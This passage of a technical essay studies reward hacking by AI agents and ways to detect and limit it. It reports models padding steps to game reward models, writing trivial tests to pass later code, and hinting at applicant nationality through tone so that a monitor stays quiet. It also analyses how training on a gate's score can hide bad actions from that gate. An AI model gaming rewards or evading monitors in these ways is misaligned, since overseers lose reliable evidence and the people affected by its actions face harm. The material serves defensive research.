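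On 107 grade-school problems, the search found 44 exploits, meaning edits that raised a Qwen reward model's average step score, by up to 0.294. Padding accounted for most of the effect. When the lowest step score replaced the average, the search found only one exploit. On harder problems, it found 19 exploits that raised the lowest score, but the largest gain was 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the average.

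A search of this kind can suggest that most cells are safe, but it puts no upper bound on the worst remaining exploit. In a simulated grid with known weaknesses, Shihab and Afrin reduced the exploits in the searched cells almost to zero. Raising the share of repaired cells from 55% to 82% left the worst exploit unchanged, at 95% of its original strength. With 96% repaired, an exploit with 62% of the original strength remained.

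A limit on the worst case requires more information:

largest remaining gain ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the largest gain among the tested attacks, L is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance between attacks, and r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. With rough estimates for the Qwen model, the formula gave 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, well above the largest exploit in the search. For a repair agent, which can write any command and receive any output, nobody knows how to establish L or r.

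The stress tests helped repair the score. After Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model on the exploits, attacks worked on two to four of 54 unseen problems instead of eight. However, the strongest attack kept 53% to 64% of its original gain, depending on the training run. The mean squared error of the scores also rose, from 0.342 to as much as 0.385, so a repair can make a score less suitable for a gate with a fixed threshold. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked as well as training on the strongest attack from each cell. All the exploits in the repair were of one type, so the experiment doesn't show that the repair protects against other types.

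### Bringing in real results

The most reliable protection is to base most of the reward on the verifier's result. In SWE-RM's combined reward, a passing patch never scores lower than a failing one, and some methods add step bonuses only after success. An agent can then gain little by exploiting the reward model's errors. But every episode has to run to the end, so the reward model no longer replaces full rollouts, and the agent can still exploit gaps in the tests.

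A cheaper option is to finish a random share q of the episodes and correct their rewards. If s is the score and R is the real outcome, the rewards are

unfinished episode: s

finished episode: s + (R − s)/q

Over many episodes, the average reward equals the average outcome, however wrong the score is. Suppose the developer finishes 10% of the episodes in which the agent runs the useless command. The other 90% earn 0.95 each. A finished episode earns −8.55 if it fails and 1.45 if it succeeds. With a 5% success rate, the average reward across all the episodes is 0.05. Gill and colleagues finished a quarter of the attempts in some of their training runs but didn't weight them this way, so their predictions could still bias the average.

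The correction adds noise. If half the episodes succeed, the variance of a real outcome is 0.25, while the variance of the corrected reward is 0.25 + 9 × M, where M is the mean squared error of the score. A score that is always 0.5 has an M of 0.25, which makes the variance ten times as large. The developer would need about ten times as many episodes for an equally precise average, which cancels the saving in full rollouts. With an M of 0.05, the variance is 2.8 times as large, and the developer needs about 28% of the original number of full rollouts. The saving therefore depends on how accurately the score predicts outcomes. Dividing the rewards by their group's standard deviation would also interfere with the correction.

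The developer can also use real results to decide when to stop training, by verifying some episodes at each checkpoint and returning to the best checkpoint if verified success falls while the score rises. In Choudhury's ALFWorld run, this could have kept the success rate at 82% instead of 70%. With 134 test games per checkpoint, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors, but a five-point fall would be hard to distinguish from chance. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Stopping limits such losses, but the agent learns nothing further until the developer improves the reward.

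### Approval without credit for later results

Some reward hacking takes more than one step, as when an agent first makes an evaluation easier and then passes it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for this by changing which rewards an action receives:

credit for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. What happens afterward doesn't add to the action's credit, so the agent can learn a long plan only if each step already looks useful to the overseer.

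In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the test-writing step when the code later passed, so the model learned to write trivial tests. Models trained with MONA received less reward during training but did better on held-out tests.

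In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

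MONA doesn't prevent one-step exploits, such as hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect. It can also keep the agent from learning a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. For example, a repair agent would get little approval for the trial edit at step 14 unless the overseer realised that a wrong edit could still reveal the fault. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need the method. Their language-model experiments had only two steps per episode.

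MONA's protection requires that each step be credited only with its own approval score, and that this score not depend on what happened after the agent's actions. The second requirement excludes most step-level reward models that predict success, because they learn from continuations or outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model finish each loan episode and using the result as approval. The agent again gave hints about nationality, this time to the frozen copy. A model trained on human judgments of whether a step looks sensible would be closer to what they recommend.

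### Training on the gate's score

A developer who has a gate may also want to use its score as a training reward. Suppose an agent proposes ten bad actions per 1,000, and the gate catches nine of them. Training on the score then removes 99% of the kind the gate catches and none of the kind it misses:

| Per 1,000 proposed actions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions the gate catches | 9 | 0.09 |
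| Bad actions the gate misses | 1 | 1 |
| All bad proposals | 10 | 1.09 |
| Share of bad proposals caught | 90% | 8% |
| Bad actions that run | 1 | 1 |

The gate would still catch 90% of the bad actions in a test set from the untrained agent, but it catches almost none of those the trained agent proposes. The user is no safer than before while the gate is running.

The number of bad actions that run rises if the agent replaces detectable bad actions with ones that the gate misses. Let f be the share of the 8.91 removed actions that it replaces in this way, and let g be the share of the originally missed kind that training also removes. The number that run is then

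1 − g + 8.91f

If f is 10% and g is zero, the number almost doubles, to 1.89. If f is 100% and g is still zero, it rises to 9.91. Even if training removes all of the originally missed kind, the number still rises when f is above 11%. With no replacement and g at 50%, it falls to 0.5.

An agent is more likely to replace one bad action with another when the first helps it earn its reward. If it deletes a user's whole browser history because that is the quickest way to clear one site, it has a reason to find another shortcut, whereas an agent that sometimes mistypes a path has no such reason. Training against the bad actions the score can detect is more likely to remove those it originally missed if both have the same cause, such as a general habit of not checking which files a command will change.

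There is a good case for training on the score anyway. After training, the gate blocks 0.09 bad actions per 1,000 instead of nine, so it interrupts fewer episodes. If the gate fails, or someone uses the agent without it, about one bad action per 1,000 will run instead of ten. Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of training can reduce bad behaviour, not just make it harder to detect. Training on the Auditor's output lowered the rate of cheating on code from 56.9% to 18.4%, as measured by GPT-4 rather than the Auditor.

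The main objection is that the gate's alarms stop being independent evidence. After training, they fall to 0.09 per 1,000 whether f is zero or 100%. A developer who looks only at the alarms therefore can't tell an agent that runs one bad action per 1,000 from one that runs about ten. The danger grows if the developer gives the agent more permissions because alarms are rare.

The loan experiment is an example of a quiet monitor. The monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalties stayed close to zero while the model used nationality in its decisions. The decisions were more accurate than should have been possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in otherwise identical applications confirmed that the model was using it. But the experiment doesn't show that training on the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions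 of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hinted at nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it.

### Keeping one source of evidence out of training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, recommends hiding a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A reward that depends on this reasoning can teach a model to leave out signs of misbehaviour while still misbehaving. The guidelines also recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. OpenAI thus trains against bad behaviour that graders can detect in other ways and keeps the reasoning for monitoring.

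Such a separation is easy to break by mistake. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research discusses cases in which OpenAI's graders accidentally had access to the reasoning, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking during training how reliably monitors can still detect unsafe behaviour, which could also catch such an accident.

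A developer can train on one score and gate with another. If the second model catches half of the bad actions that the first one misses, the number of bad actions that run in the example falls from 1 to 0.5. But two reward models may have the same weaknesses. All the exploits that Shihab and Afrin found on the Qwen model also raised the score of a second reward model, although the increases were tiny, and 93% of the second model's exploits worked on the Qwen model. Giving the two models different inputs should help more than training the same kind of model twice. For example, the training score could come from the agent's commands and the gate's score from a preview of the files that each command would change.

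Another option is an evaluator that neither rewards the agent nor blocks its actions. It takes fewer resources than full rollouts and doesn't interrupt anyone. It stays independent only if the developer rarely acts on its results, because picking the highest-scoring of 32 checkpoints is best-of-32 selection on that score. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward model may also be unable to detect the problem from the start.

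Random full rollouts are the most independent check. The developer picks some episodes at random, lets them finish regardless of their scores, and runs the verifier. The selection must be random because checking only low-scoring episodes would miss bad episodes with high scores. At least some of these results should stay out of the rewards, or the agent may learn to exploit the verifier too.

### How many audits are enough

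Suppose a score's prediction of success or failure used to match the verifier in 90% of episodes, and the developer wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the lower one, the number of random audits needed is about

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm:

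| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

If the developer must also estimate the old accuracy from a sample, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 540 audits before the change and 540 after. Gill and colleagues' training runs had 16,000 episodes. One check of 250 episodes is under 2% of a run that size, and ten checks during the run would be about 16%.

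Overall accuracy can hide a serious local failure. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on one type of repair that makes up a tenth of the episodes, the overall figure only falls to 85%. Detecting that drop takes about 250 random audits. A developer who already suspects that type of repair could detect the failure with fewer than ten random audits of it.

Audits can also resolve the question that the gate's alarms couldn't. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random actions that the gate allowed, each from a different episode, and investigates if at least two are bad. An agent that still runs one bad action per 1,000 would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time. If the agent had replaced every bad action the gate can detect with one it can't, the figure would be about 80%. Detecting a smaller change, such as an increase from one to two bad actions per 1,000, takes at least 8,000 checks. The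 auditor must also be able to recognise the kinds of harm that the gate misses.
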